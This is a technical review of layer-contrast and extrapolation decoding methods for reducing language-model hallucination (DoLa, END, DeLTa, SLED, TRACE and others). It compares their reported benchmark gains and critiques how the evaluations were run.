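The method extrapolates only when the size of the change from one layer to the next shifts sharply at the end of the model. It then takes the most probable tokens and keeps those whose probability rises or falls steadily over the last ten layers. It fits a straight line to each token's probabilities and extends it about five layers past the end of the model. For example, if the probability of "1987" falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.31 over layers 23 to 32, while that of "1986" rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.28,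 then at an imaginary layer 37 "1987" would have 0.26 and "1986" would have 0.38, so "1986" would become the more probable token.

The ablations on LLaMA-7B separate the two changes. All scores are TruthfulQA percentages.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary decoding with extrapolation | 26.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
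| DoLa with extrapolation | 34.3 | 62.8 | 33.6 |
| Minimum entropy, no extrapolation | 32.7 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Minimum entropy with extrapolation (full method) | 36.1 | 63.7 | 37.0 |
| Maximum entropy with extrapolation | 30.2 | 58.1 | 30.5 |
| Random layer with extrapolation | 29.3 | 56.7 | 27.4 |
| Full method, extrapolating all tokens | 30.5 | 54.4 | 29.5 |

Without extrapolation, choosing the layer by entropy scores 0.5 points higher on MC1 (about four questions) than choosing it by divergence, as DoLa does, but lower on MC2 and MC3. With extrapolation, it beats DoLa's rule by 1.8 points on MC1 and 3.4 on MC3. Choosing the layer with the highest entropy does barely better than choosing one at random, which fits the idea that a layer with a flat distribution offers little to contrast with. Extrapolating every token removes most of the benefit, so limiting it to tokens that rise or fall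 steadily seems to matter.

The gains are smaller on other models and tests, and with the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, the full method scores lower on MC1 (29.9) than both DoLa (30.5) and ordinary decoding (31.7). Across the four LLaMA sizes, it beats DoLa by 1.2 to 2.4 points in the share of open-ended answers that are both true and informative, and by 0.3 to 0.9 points on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR.

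### Fitting a line to the logits

A simpler form of extrapolation works on logits and drops the contrast altogether. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a least-squares line to each token's logits, from a chosen starting layer to the last, and read that line at a target layer $T$:

$$\hat z(v)=\hat\beta_0(v)+\hat\beta_1(v)\,T.$$

The slope $\hat\beta_1(v)$ is the average growth of the token's logit per layer. DeLTa then applies the plausibility filter and converts the new logits into probabilities. It uses validation to choose the starting layer from the six before the last, and to set the target at either the last layer or half a layer beyond it.

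If the line uses only the last two layers and the target is half a layer past the end, the new logit is the final one plus half of its last change. This rewards late growth, much as DoLa does. Reading the line at the last layer itself smooths the logits instead. With three layers, the result is

$$\hat z=\tfrac{5}{6}z_L+\tfrac{1}{3}z_{L-1}-\tfrac{1}{6}z_{L-2}.$$

A logit that rises steadily from 2 to 4 to 6 stays at 6, but one that jumps from 0 to 6 in the last layer drops to 5. Smoothing therefore penalises sudden late jumps, whereas END rewards a steep rise. The best target in validation was beyond the last layer in only two of the 15 combinations of model and test, both on TruthfulQA.

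In five of the remaining combinations, the settings chosen in validation fit a line through the logits of the last two layers and evaluate it at the last layer. This returns the final logits, so DeLTa only applies the filter. When He and colleagues test the filter alone as a baseline, its scores in those five cases are identical to DeLTa's. Each cell below gives the scores for ordinary decoding, the filter alone and DeLTa, in that order.

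| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 |
| TriviaQA | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 |
| Natural Questions | 11.5 / 13.0 / 13.0 | 16.0 / 18.2 / 17.9 | 14.0 / 16.4 / 16.4 |
| StrategyQA | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 |
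| GSM8K | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the models sampled their answers, the whole gain comes from the filter. The line improves results on StrategyQA, where DeLTa beats the filter alone by 2.8 to 6.1 points, and on GSM8K in two of the three models. The layers therefore helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Comparisons with ordinary decoding are less fair, because He and colleagues applied a repetition penalty to every other method.

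They also report that straight lines fit the logits better near the top of the model, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is partly because the lines near the top cover fewer layers, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The calculation slows down some models, with Llama-3.1-8B dropping from 33.1 to 6.5 tokens per second and Mistral-7B from 27.4 to 7.5.

### Treating the difference as a gradient

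SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding), which Jianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adjusts the final logits. Training improves a model by following a gradient, the direction in which its error falls fastest. SLED treats the difference between an earlier layer's logits and the final ones as an approximate gradient. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), SLED uses this comparison to estimate knowledge that the final output doesn't fully express, then moves the output towards that estimate.

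If $q$ is the estimated distribution, a gradient step that reduces its KL divergence from the final distribution has the form

$$z'(v)=z_L(v)+\alpha\,\big(q(v)-p_L(v)\big).$$

A token's score rises if the estimate gives it more probability than the final layer does. The constant $\alpha$, called the evolution rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the final layer gives "1987" a probability of 0.6 and "1986" 0.3, while the estimate swaps these values. At $\alpha=1$, "1987" goes from being twice as likely as "1986" to 1.1 times as likely. At $\alpha=2$, "1986" becomes more likely than "1987". Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one step can change the log ratio of two candidates by at most $2\alpha$, whereas DoLa's log ratio has no such limit.

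SLED compares only the top few tokens, and users must set both the number of tokens and the rate. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports contacting SLED's developers for help reproducing it, then searching a grid of settings on GSM8K for each model. Even then, SLED failed on a question about whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. Its answer correctly said the event is for athletes with disabilities but wrongly excluded Blue, who has a disability.

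Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind END, later tested SLED in *LayerCake*, a paper promoting a competing method. SLED raised MC1 by 0.5 to 1.3 points on two Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, its accuracy was 6.6 to 7.9 points below that of ordinary decoding.

### Entropy over the prompt

Activation Decoding multiplies a candidate's final probability by $e^{-\lambda E(v)}$, the same factor as END, but computes the entropy across positions in the prompt instead of across layers. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, which proposes the method, builds on the account of recall in which a model adds related attributes to the subject's hidden state. If the model knows who owns Beats Music, applying the output matrix to the hidden state at "Music" should give "Apple" a high probability, while applying it at most other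 positions should not.

The method reads one upper layer, such as layer 26 of 32, at every position $i$ of the prompt. With $s_i(v)$ for the probability of candidate $v$ there, it computes

$$a_i(v)=\frac{e^{s_i(v)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(v)}},\qquad E(v)=-\sum_i a_i(v)\ln a_i(v).$$

A low value means that a few words of the prompt point to the candidate much more strongly than the other words do. END would compare the candidate's probability across layers at the last position, so a candidate could have low entropy by one measure and high entropy by the other.

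The evidence for this signal bears more directly on truth than the evidence for END does. The researchers took questions from COUNTERFACT and checked whether Llama-2-7B-chat's answer was among the top 50 tokens read from the subject's state. In a set of answers they judged by hand, 81% of correct answers and 24% of incorrect ones were among those tokens. In a second set, where the wrong answers were false objects supplied by the dataset, such as "Manila" for "Rome", the figures were 63% and 37%. The prompt entropy separated true from false answers in the second set with an AUROC of about 0.75. A signal that only detects names could not explain this result, because the true and false answers were of the same kind. The signal may still measure association rather than truth, since a wrong city can also have strong links to the subject.

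The paper reports gains of up to 8.6 points on TruthfulQA, which are hard to reconcile with the formula as printed. Each $s_i(v)$ lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, and no position's share can be more than 2.72 times another's. This keeps the entropy within about 0.12 nats of its maximum. With $\lambda$ at most 1, the method can change the ratio of two candidates' probabilities by no more than 13%, whereas END with 16 layers can change it 16-fold. A 13% change would alter which candidate ranks first only when the two are nearly tied. Either such near-ties are common at decisive tokens, or the code scales the scores differently.

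### Disrupting attention

LayerCake does not read predictions from middle layers at all. It runs the model a second time with part of its attention blocked, then favours tokens that lose probability as a result. In layers 0 to 4, it blocks excessive attention to punctuation and to the marker that opens the text. In a separate run, it blocks attention to content words in layers 5 to 16. For each type of blocking, the score is

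$$(1+\alpha)\ln p(v)-\ln p_{\text{blocked}}(v),$$

and the method averages the two. In one example, the question asks for the most popular sport in Japan. The intact model's answer is "Baseball" and the disrupted one's is "Sumo", so subtracting the second prediction strengthens "Baseball".

On Llama-2-7B, LayerCake raised MC1 from 34.2 to 37.7 and TriviaQA accuracy from 41.1 to 51.1. In the ablations, blocking content words in layers 5 to 16 gives an MC1 of 37.7, but blocking them in layers 17 to 27 or 28 to 31 gives about 29, which is worse than ordinary decoding. The useful contrast comes from disturbing the stage at which the model gathers information from the question, well below the layers that DoLa and END often use. Combining the two types of blocking gives the same MC1 as blocking content words alone.

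### Choosing between complete answers

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that no single correction can suit every question, because failures differ. In some, earlier layers support the true answer and later ones suppress it, while in others several answers keep competing through much of the network. TRACE selects a correction for each question from the way the layers rank a list of supplied answers. It works as follows:

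1. Run the model on the question with each answer and apply the logit lens at every layer. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens is its score at that layer.
2. Check whether the layers from the middle to the second to last express one pattern of preference, which may vary in strength or reverse.
3. If they express several patterns, find the layer that separates the answers most sharply and consider using its ranking.
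4. If they express one pattern, use one of two other corrections, depending on a number calculated from the model's weights.

For the second step, TRACE subtracts the average score at each layer and measures how much the remaining scores vary along independent directions. With $\mu_j$ for the variation along direction $j$, the effective dimension is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\mu_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\mu_j^2}.$$

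It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 if it is split evenly between two. Questions with two answers always give 1, since only the gap between the answers can change. TRACE counts any value above 1.0015 as several directions, which covers about 95% of TruthfulQA questions. Ranade proves that mixing two sets of scores is not always enough in such cases. For example, if the sets are (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1), no mixture of them makes the third answer win. A different correction could therefore reach answers that mixtures cannot, but the proof does not show that those answers are more often true.

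When there are several directions, TRACE chooses the layer whose top answer has the largest lead relative to the layer's entropy over the answers. It uses that layer's ranking only if doing so changes the top answer, a middle layer has a lead at least 2.7 times the final layer's, and the final layer is quite uncertain. On one question, Qwen3-14B ranked the true answer first until the final layer, where "21 years old" took the lead. TRACE used the ranking from layer 31 instead, which put the true answer back on top.

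With one direction, nine of the 15 models tested use a second score, which blends the final logits with those of earlier layers and favours tokens that have been rising. If this score separates the top two answers more clearly than the final layer does, TRACE either uses it or computes twice the final score minus the second score. The subtraction can reject an answer that both scores rank first. Suppose the final scores of two answers are −1.0 and −1.2, and the second scores are −2.0 and −2.9. The first answer is ahead on both, but the subtraction gives 0.0 and 0.5, so TRACE picks the second answer. In a two-answer test, the subtraction can overturn the final layer's choice only when the earlier layers support that choice more strongly than the final layer does.

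The other six models fall back on layer 0, the word embedding, whenever the final layer's highest score for any answer is low. Layer 0's score for an answer depends only on which tokens follow which, so it is no evidence of whether the answer fits the question. TRACE excludes this layer from its other steps for a similar reason.

### What produces TRACE's gains

Ranade used the same settings for all 15 models on TruthfulQA and two parts of HaluEval. MC1 rose in all 45 combinations of model and test, by 12.3 points on average. The average gain was 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and 15.1 on the HaluEval tests, which have two answers per question. Gemma-3-1B had the largest gain, from 30.2% to 77.4% on HaluEval's summaries.

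Guessing gives 50% on a two-answer test, so a score of 30.2% means the model picks the wrong summary most of the time. In 17 of the 30 HaluEval combinations, the unmodified model scored below 50%. HaluEval's false texts may be easier for models to predict because a language model wrote them. Reversing a tendency to pick the false text raises the score without requiring any knowledge of the facts. On the summaries, always picking the opposite answer would have matched or beaten TRACE for 10 of the 13 models that started below 50%.

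Phi-4-Reasoning's results are the clearest sign that wording matters. Its score on the summaries rose from 26% to 56%, and the whole gain came from layer 0, which has no access to the document being summarised.

The TruthfulQA results are better evidence that middle layers contain something useful, because TRACE mostly returns to a middle layer's ranking there. With both one-direction corrections removed, the average gain over all 45 combinations was 2.1 points, all of it from TruthfulQA, where the gain was about 6.3 points. This agrees with the finding that some correct answers rank highest in the middle layers and are overtaken later.

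Wording may still contribute here. One question asks about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. The true answer is a full sentence that denies any connection, and the false ones are mostly single words such as "cunning". All 15 models chose a false answer at the final layer, and TRACE corrected 12 of them. Three of those corrections used the third layer, where the logit lens is least reliable. Many words in a long sentence are easy to predict from the ones before, which can raise the sentence's average score at such a layer.

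Ranade compared TRACE only with unmodified models, not with DoLa or END. Its fixed settings prevent tuning for each model, but the rule may still suit these three tests better than others. TRACE takes 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary scoring. It also needs a list of finished answers, so it cannot help a model write one.

### Estimating how much a candidate depends on stored knowledge

The latest of these methods returns to individual tokens. DESCAPE, by Ryu and colleagues, uses the drop in a candidate's log-probability when a span of feed-forward networks outputs zero. Measuring the drop would require running the model twice for every token, so they train a small network to predict it from the state at the end of the span and the candidate's embedding. With $\hat\delta(v)$ for the predicted drop, each candidate gets the score

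$$\ln p(v)-\alpha\max\big(0,\hat\delta(v)-\tau\big)+\gamma\,b(v),$$

where $b(v)$ is 1 if the drop lies in a middle band below the threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. DESCAPE uses these scores in beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and continues the best.

Beam search alone is therefore the right baseline. Compared with it, DESCAPE raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA share from 44.9% to 48.5% and its FActScore, which checks the individual claims in longer texts, from 44.9 to 67.2. But FActScore fell slightly on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. DESCAPE also made Llama's short answers worse, lowering exact match on TriviaQA from 53.6% to 39.8%.

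### The methods compared

The table lists each method's largest reported gain over ordinary decoding. It excludes MC2, which depends on how the scores are scaled, and TruthfulQA's separate truth and information scores, which depend on refusals. The gains can't be used to rank the methods because the baselines and tests differ.

| Method | Quantity used | What it adjusts | Tuning needed | Largest gain and model |
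|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-guided extrapolation | Layer entropy; trend of probabilities | Tokens that pass the filter | Layer range, entropy rule and trigger | 18.6 points, TruthfulQA true and informative, LLaMA-33B |
| Activation Decoding | Entropy over prompt positions at one layer | Tokens that pass the filter | Layer and strength | Up to 8.6 points, TruthfulQA; 6.6 on Llama-2-7B-chat in END's tests |
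| SLED | Difference between earlier and final logits | Top few tokens | Rate and number of tokens | 7.0 points, TriviaQA exact match, Llama-3.1-8B in DESCAPE's tests |
| DeLTa | Line through the last layers' logits | Tokens that pass the filter | Starting and target layers for each model and test | 8.1 points, StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B; 6.1 over the filter alone |
| LayerCake | Change in output when attention is blocked | All tokens | Layer ranges, thresholds and strength | 10.0 points, TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B |
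| TRACE | Scores of complete answers at every layer | Supplied answers | One fixed set of values | 47.2 points, HaluEval summaries, Gemma-3-1B |
| DESCAPE | Predicted drop without a span of feed-forward networks | Candidates in beam search | Trained network, thresholds and weights | 20.1 points, FActScore, Llama-3.1-8B |

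## Do the gains hold on other models and tests?

DoLa's gains on multiple-choice questions mostly disappear outside the first LLaMA family when researchers turn its scores into probabilities. Some of its gains on other tests carry over to newer models, and developers of competing methods measured a few of these gains. There is much less evidence about END, because the researchers who retested DoLa did not test it.

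### Ten models from seven families

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and the news part of FACTOR, with six worked examples before each question. They kept the final softmax, which Chuang and colleagues had left out on TruthfulQA, so answers did not score higher just for being longer.

For each model, they first tried four ranges of layers with the usual filter threshold of 0.1. They then tried six thresholds with the best range, from 0 (no filter) to 0.9. They report results from the settings that scored best on the test questions themselves, which favours DoLa because ordinary decoding has no such settings to choose. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

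| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, DoLa at threshold 0.1 | MC1, DoLa at best threshold | FACTOR news, ordinary | FACTOR news, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.5 | 25.9 | 28.9 | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 35.0 or 37 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.9 | 29.1 | 31.7 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.8 or 35 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
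| Pythia-6.9B | 22.5 | 23.0 | 26.1 | 51.3 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 31.6 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 25.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.5 or 39 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44.2 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 82.2 | 82.4 |

LLaMA-7B is the only model that clearly gained on both tests. Pythia gained 3.6 points on MC1 but lost 3.3 on FACTOR, and the other eight models changed by about a point or less on FACTOR. With the usual threshold, DoLa lowered MC1 for eight of the ten models, and by more than 6 points for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B.

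Three models have two baselines because Da Silva and colleagues' tables give different scores for them. Qwen2-7B's lower baseline matches one of their DoLa runs to four decimal places on all three measures. That baseline is probably a copying error, in which case DoLa lowered the model's score. The researchers call most of the changes insignificant but report no statistical test.

### Answers that rise at the same layer

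Da Silva and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA. Both stayed low in the earlier layers, then began to rise at the same layer. Kim and colleagues had found much the same pattern with the tuned lens on other question sets, so a fault in one lens is unlikely to explain it.

The finding matters for DoLa because of how its score works. For a correct candidate $c$ and a wrong one $w$, the difference between their scores is

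$$s(c)-s(w)=\ln\frac{p_L(c)}{p_L(w)}-\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{p_m(w)}.$$

The first term is the preference between the two answers under ordinary decoding. The second is the contribution of the earlier layer $m$. If that layer comes before the rise and still gives both answers the same probability, the second term is zero and DoLa ranks them as ordinary decoding would.

The second term can also be large without being useful. Probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.0000001 both look like zero on a plot, but one is 100 times the other. DoLa adds this gap to the score even if it arises only because one word is more common. The plots suggest that early layers are a poor guide to which answer is true, but they don't show that contrasting with those layers has little effect.

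They also leave LLaMA-7B's gain unexplained, since Da Silva and colleagues describe the simultaneous rise as general. The researchers looked for differences between models that might explain the results. They considered whether the rise comes late in newer models because developers add a second stage of training on higher-quality text. Tests on OLMo, whose intermediate versions are public, did not support this. Its late rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, less than 4% of its training, and the second stage made no clear difference. The researchers also found no pattern involving the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other architectural features.

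Another measure was more promising. Da Silva and colleagues compared the residual stream $r$ with each update $h$ that attention or a feed-forward network adds to it:

$$A(r,h)=\left(1+\frac{r\cdot h}{\|r\|\,\|h\|}\right)\big(\|r\|-\|h\|\big).$$

They call this quantity "apathy". It is high when the stream is much larger than the update and the two point in similar directions, so the update changes little. In some models it stayed low for many layers and seemed to start increasing at the layer where the answers began to rise. They made this comparison by eye, and it does not predict which models DoLa will help.

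### What a shared starting layer means for END

Da Silva and colleagues did not test cross-layer entropy, so their finding weakens the case for it less directly. Two probability curves that start to rise at the same layer can still have different shapes afterwards, but the shared start limits how much their entropies can differ. Suppose END reads 16 layers and only the last four come after the rise. Almost all of each candidate's probability across the 16 layers is then in those four, so its effective number of layers is between about 1 and 4. At $\lambda=1$, END can change the ratio of the two candidates' probabilities by a factor of at most about 4, rather than 16. Within that limit, it still favours whichever answer rises more steeply, whether or not that answer is correct.

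Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that growth across layers can reflect a fact, an instruction or a mistake that the model is becoming more confident in. However, the simultaneous rise for true and false answers to the same question does not show whether END separates names from function words.

Confident errors in newer models are a harder case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and a version of each trained to follow instructions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The instruction-tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as the base models. In Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

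Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare confident right and wrong answers. In both groups, the top token settled only in about the last 15% of the layers, and the two groups followed nearly the same path until then. A measure based on the shape of that path would therefore have little to detect, although the study did not compute cross-layer entropy.

They also tried five ways of reducing such errors without retraining, including DoLa. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. This was expected for DoLa, because its plausibility filter leaves few alternatives to such confident predictions. Huang and colleagues favour changing the training objective and have their own method for doing so.

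### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues report much better TruthfulQA results for DoLa than Da Silva and colleagues do. DoLa improved MC1 on all ten models Sakai's team tested, raising it from 31.6% to 35.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams tested Mistral-7B-v0.1, which makes it easier to find out why their results differ.

| Test of Mistral-7B-v0.1 | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, ordinary decoding | 30.8 | 48.0 |
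| Sakai and colleagues, DoLa | 35.1 | 56.3 |
| Da Silva and colleagues, ordinary decoding | 31.6 | 48.1 |
| Da Silva and colleagues, DoLa with softmax | 31.6 | 48.2 |
| Da Silva and colleagues, DoLa without softmax | 33.5 | 62.8 |
| Da Silva and colleagues, length bonus only | 36.2 | 64.3 |

Much of Sakai and colleagues' gain probably comes from a bonus for longer answers, because they followed the original scoring procedure, which omits the softmax on this test. On all ten of Da Silva and colleagues' models, a length bonus alone gave a higher MC1 than DoLa without the softmax.

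The results for the attention rules are another reason to suspect the scoring. Sakai and colleagues tried two rules based on how concentrated attention is, and a third that picks the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the final layer's. On Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa's rule and all three attention rules scored 35.5% or 35.6% on MC1 and differed by at most 0.1 points on the other measures. Such similar scores would be expected if the earlier layers' predictions were nearly flat, as Yu and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned version of this model. Their remedy is to skip eight middle layers and run the rest of the model, which avoids reading a prediction from a layer that has not formed one.

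Across all ten models, choosing the layer by attention worked about as well as choosing it by vocabulary distributions. DoLa's rule had the highest or joint highest MC1 on seven models, while at least one of the three attention rules had a higher MC3 than DoLa on eight. Sakai and colleagues also found that using a single attention head, the sixth of 32, raised LLaMA-7B's MC3 to 38.4%, versus 30.5% for DoLa. They picked it from three heads that differed most from the average and tested it on the same benchmark, so the figure may be too high. The head did rank first in three of five random samples of 100 questions.

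The FACTOR results are better evidence for DoLa, because the original procedure keeps the softmax on this test. On the Wikipedia part, DoLa raised accuracy by 4.0 points on Mistral-7B, 3.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1 on Llama-3.2-3B and 3.9 on Phi-2. With 2,994 questions, gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. On the news part, the first three models gained half a point or less, which matches the results of Da Silva and colleagues, who tested only that part. DoLa may therefore help newer models with some kinds of text but not others.

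On Gemma-2-2B, DoLa sharply lowered accuracy, from 67.7% to 46.5% on the news part and from 52.4% to 40.4% on the Wikipedia part, although it raised MC1 on TruthfulQA by 7 points. One possible cause is that early layers give almost all the probability to one token, as Da Silva and colleagues found in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The other tokens then have tiny probabilities, and dividing by such small values can reorder them more or less at random.

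### Written answers

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports more favourable results for DoLa on newer models in open-ended answers, though the paper introduces a competing method, ActLCD, whose developers had an interest in outperforming DoLa. ActLCD uses a small trained network to decide at each token whether to apply DoLa's contrast or decode normally. The developers argue that constant contrast makes a model "overthink" easy tokens. In training, the network is penalised five times as much for missing a useful contrast as for applying an unnecessary one.

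The tests covered five models from 2024. The table shows four of them, with ordinary decoding first and DoLa second. The TruthfulQA score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, ActLCD | LongFact | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 → 40.8 | 44.7 | 88.4 → 84.4 | 67.8 → 69.2 | 56.0 → 56.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 → 48.4 | 57.4 | 89.6 → 90.3 | 69.6 → 67.4 | 60.1 → 57.0 |
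| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 37.9 → 51.8 | 57.7 | 81.3 → 80.0 | 73.5 → 71.0 | 53.2 → 51.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 → 41.8 | 43.4 | 91.5 → 92.8 | 74.8 → 73.5 | 82.1 → 81.2 |

DoLa raised the TruthfulQA score by 13 to 14 points on three of these models and lowered it by 8 on GLM-4. More informative answers account for most of each gain, but the share of true answers also rose by 5 to 8 points. If DoLa also reduced refusals, as it did for the first LLaMA models, the share of true answers among those the models attempted must have risen by more than that. On the fifth model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the overall share of true answers rose by less than a point.

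The gains did not extend to the other tests. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, DoLa lowered the scores of three of the four models. Chuang and colleagues had found improvements on most reasoning tasks. On LongFact, which checks the individual claims in long answers, two models improved and two got worse. SLED did worse than DoLa on TruthfulQA with all four models, though its developers might have chosen different settings.

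DoLa also affects how well a model's confidence identifies its errors. *Decoding Uncertainty*, which was not promoting a decoder of its own, tested this on question answering, summarisation, translation and code. It ranked each model's outputs by confidence and measured how well discarding the least confident ones removed the worst. A score of 100 means the ranking works as well as possible.

On TriviaQA, DoLa reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 0.80 to 0.41 in a version of Llama-3-8B and from 0.44 to 0.26 in Zephyr-7B. Part of this fall occurs because the plausibility filter leaves fewer tokens to share the probability. The models' greater certainty was not a better guide to quality. When the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the whole output, the average score across the tasks fell from 23.6 to 19.7 for Llama-3 and from 21.0 to 19.1 for Llama-2-7B-chat,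 and barely changed for Zephyr, from 30.5 to 30.8.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Promoting stored knowledge could make a model ignore newer information in its prompt. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* using MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several linked facts. They gave Llama-2 chat models invented facts and checked whether the answers followed them. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the television programme WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. It then asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of WWE Velocity's creator holds citizenship. The expected answer is German.

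The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ordinary decoding first and DoLa second. The last row uses MeLLo, which breaks a question into steps and looks up the relevant edit.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 worked examples | 68.5 → 52.3 | 78.3 → 58.3 |
| 10 worked examples | 81.3 → 66.5 | 86.1 → 70.2 |
| 10 examples with written reasoning | 82.5 → 62.5 | 86.3 → 70.3 |
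| MeLLo | 54.5 → 39.4 | 63.8 → 35.6 |

The losses are large and consistent. Bi and colleagues attribute them to the model's overconfidence in its own knowledge, and found that the scores of tokens for the new facts fell while those for the old facts rose. We would expect this from DoLa's formula, because predictions of words copied from the prompt tend to settle early. Their probability then grows little in the upper layers, so the contrast penalises them. END would penalise such words too, because a flat curve has high cross-layer entropy, but Bi and colleagues did not test END.

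Some of the loss may come from the several steps of reasoning that MQuAKE questions require, since DoLa reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks in some newer models even without a conflict. Asking the same kind of question with true facts in the prompt would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the conflict. The edits are also invented, such as a German-speaking United States, and a plausible update might change a model's answer more easily. The results show that DoLa weakens a model's use of its prompt, but they are only indirect evidence that it makes models keep using outdated facts.

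Contrast can also have the opposite effect, depending on what the method subtracts. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions made with and without the new fact in the prompt, and favoured tokens that the new fact made more likely. It also boosted words related to the edit. On MQuAKE, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 84.6% for Llama-2-13B-chat and from 31.6% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Many of the failures without this method were close. In one, the old answer, "French", led the new one, "English", by only 0.5 logits, which made it about 1.7 times as likely.

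However, Huang points out that if a passage in the prompt contains a wrong date, this kind of contrast can make an answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

### Problems with the tests

Many published differences on TruthfulQA are small enough to be chance. With 817 questions, a score near 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points in either direction. Comparing two methods on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. In Sakai and colleagues' results for LLaMA-33B, only DoLa was right on 111 questions, and only the rule that picks the layer with the most spread-out attention was right on 87. This difference of 2.9 points on MC1 is weak evidence that DoLa is better, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the methods were equally good.

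END's largest MC1 gain was about seven questions. By the same kind of test, that gain would be significant at the usual 5% level only if END switched no more than nine answers in total, counting both right to wrong and wrong to right. Wu and colleagues don't report how many answers switched.

Results for the same model also vary between papers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Wu and colleagues found that DoLa raised MC1 by 0.2 points and left MC2 almost unchanged. Bi and colleagues found that DoLa lowered MC1 by 4.7 points and raised MC2 by 6.2. This gain in MC2 may reflect only the scale of the scores, so it is weak evidence that DoLa made the model more truthful.

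Open-ended scores also depend on the judge. Da Silva and colleagues left out the open-ended form because the original judge was no longer available. With ordinary greedy decoding, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 70.3% on truth with Wu and colleagues' judge and 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in the ActLCD tests. The 12-point gap, which may partly reflect different prompts, is almost twice END's gain on that model.

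Multiplying truth by informativeness, as in the ActLCD paper, does not fully correct for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions out of 100, answers 30 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and every attempted answer is informative. Refusals count as true but uninformative, so the model scores 70% on truth and 60% on informativeness. The product is 42%, although only 30% of its answers are both true and informative. A method that reduces refusals can therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the product shows, depending on how many of the new answers are right.

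Tests of longer answers can reward extra detail. The ActLCD paper counts the correct claims in a LongFact answer as a share of 128 and does not cap the result at 100%. With DoLa, Gemma-2-9B averaged 104%, or about 133 correct claims per answer. DoLa reduced the share of the model's claims that were correct by 0.1 points but raised the score combining both measures by 1.3 points, because the answers contained more correct claims.

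### Tests still missing for END

Sakai and colleagues cite END but do not test it. A useful retest would apply it to the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues used, with and without the final softmax, and choose $\lambda$ on separate questions. It would also need the control for refusals that Wu and colleagues left out, with the plausibility filter kept on. END should also be tested on prompts that conflict with the model's memory.

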